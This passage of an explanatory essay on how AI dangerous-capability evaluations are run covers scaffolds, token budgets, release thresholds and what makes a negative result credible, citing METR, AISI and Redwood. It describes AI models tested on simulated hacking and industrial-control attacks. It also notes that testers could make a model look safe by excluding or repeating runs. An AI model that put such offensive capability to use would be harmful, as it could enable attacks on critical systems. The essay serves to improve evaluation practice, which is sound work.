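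More training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may perform better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. Training it on such demonstrations could then fail to bring out its best performance.

### When the scaffold supplies the skill

A scaffold can also make a model look more capable than it is, because people may have supplied much of the skill, as they did with GAVEL's action rules. In a test for dangerous capabilities, experts might write the difficult part of the task into the scaffold.

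The combined system still matters for judging risk if the people likely to misuse it could build or obtain the same scaffold. If they couldn't, the result is weak evidence about the danger they pose, which is a good reason to consider what different attackers could do, as AISI does. Separating practice tasks from final ones, as METR does, also helps, because a scaffold that works only on the practice tasks has probably been fitted to them. Evaluators could also run the scaffold with a much weaker model. If that also succeeds, the stronger model probably isn't the main source of the skill.

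Overestimates can also do harm by delaying useful systems, drawing attention away from greater dangers, and making people take later warnings less seriously. METR (2024) tries to avoid being "overly conservative" in its example protocol for evaluations. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model would be five times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Restricting a model is then the better choice whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 17%. A model that failed only the weak test, and so has a 41% probability of being dangerous, should be restricted, while one that failed the better test, and so has a 9% probability, could be released.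 If releasing a dangerous model were twenty times as bad, the limit would fall below 5%, and neither failure would justify release.

Some critics object to public elicitation work altogether. In the LessWrong forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant argues that evaluators either miss the relevant capabilities and create false confidence, or publish work that makes models more capable. Another doubts that scaffolds add so much, noting that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a basic command-line tool, compared with 74% with more scaffolding. Evaluators could publish their results but keep the most effective scaffolds private, which would reduce the problem but make the results harder to check.

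### What makes a negative result credible

Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. METR asks testers to read every final run that fell short of the best possible score, explain why the agent failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Another team can then test that claim by looking for such an improvement. METR also treats it as a warning sign if the score drops significantly after testers exclude or repeat supposedly faulty runs, because testers could use these choices to make a model look safe. Registering the plan before the test, as *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues proposes, would make this harder.

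Outside testers often have to rely on the developer for part of this information. METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk if current trends held, but this judgment relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation and expected capabilities, so its reliability depends on whether those statements are accurate.

The testers should also try several scaffolds, because the best one depends on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop of actions and results, while GPT-5 did better with a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. A test that used only one of these scaffolds would have put one of the models at a disadvantage.

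The token budget for a test should be at least as large as a real user could afford. AISI's hacking attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. An individual could pay for one such attempt, and a well-funded group for thousands. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, suggests using the cost per success to choose a budget. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts produce 1 success when each attempt costs $2, 20 successes at $10 and 25 at $40. The cost per success is then $200, $50 and $160. A user who wants the lowest cost per success would stop at $10 per attempt. But the $40 attempts produce five more successes, so someone with more money might continue. Testers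 who want to know the limit of a capability should therefore also check whether results have stopped improving. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound.

Even a careful negative result goes out of date as scaffolds improve and tokens become cheaper. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned systems, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model when it is released to the public.

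AISI was careful to limit what it concluded from a negative result in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the parts of the simulation that involved ordinary computers, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. AISI also reported that performance on its simulated attacks was still improving at the budget limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. Because the model had changed, this doesn't show that the first result was wrong for the version AISI tested, but anyone still relying on that result would have underestimated the new version.
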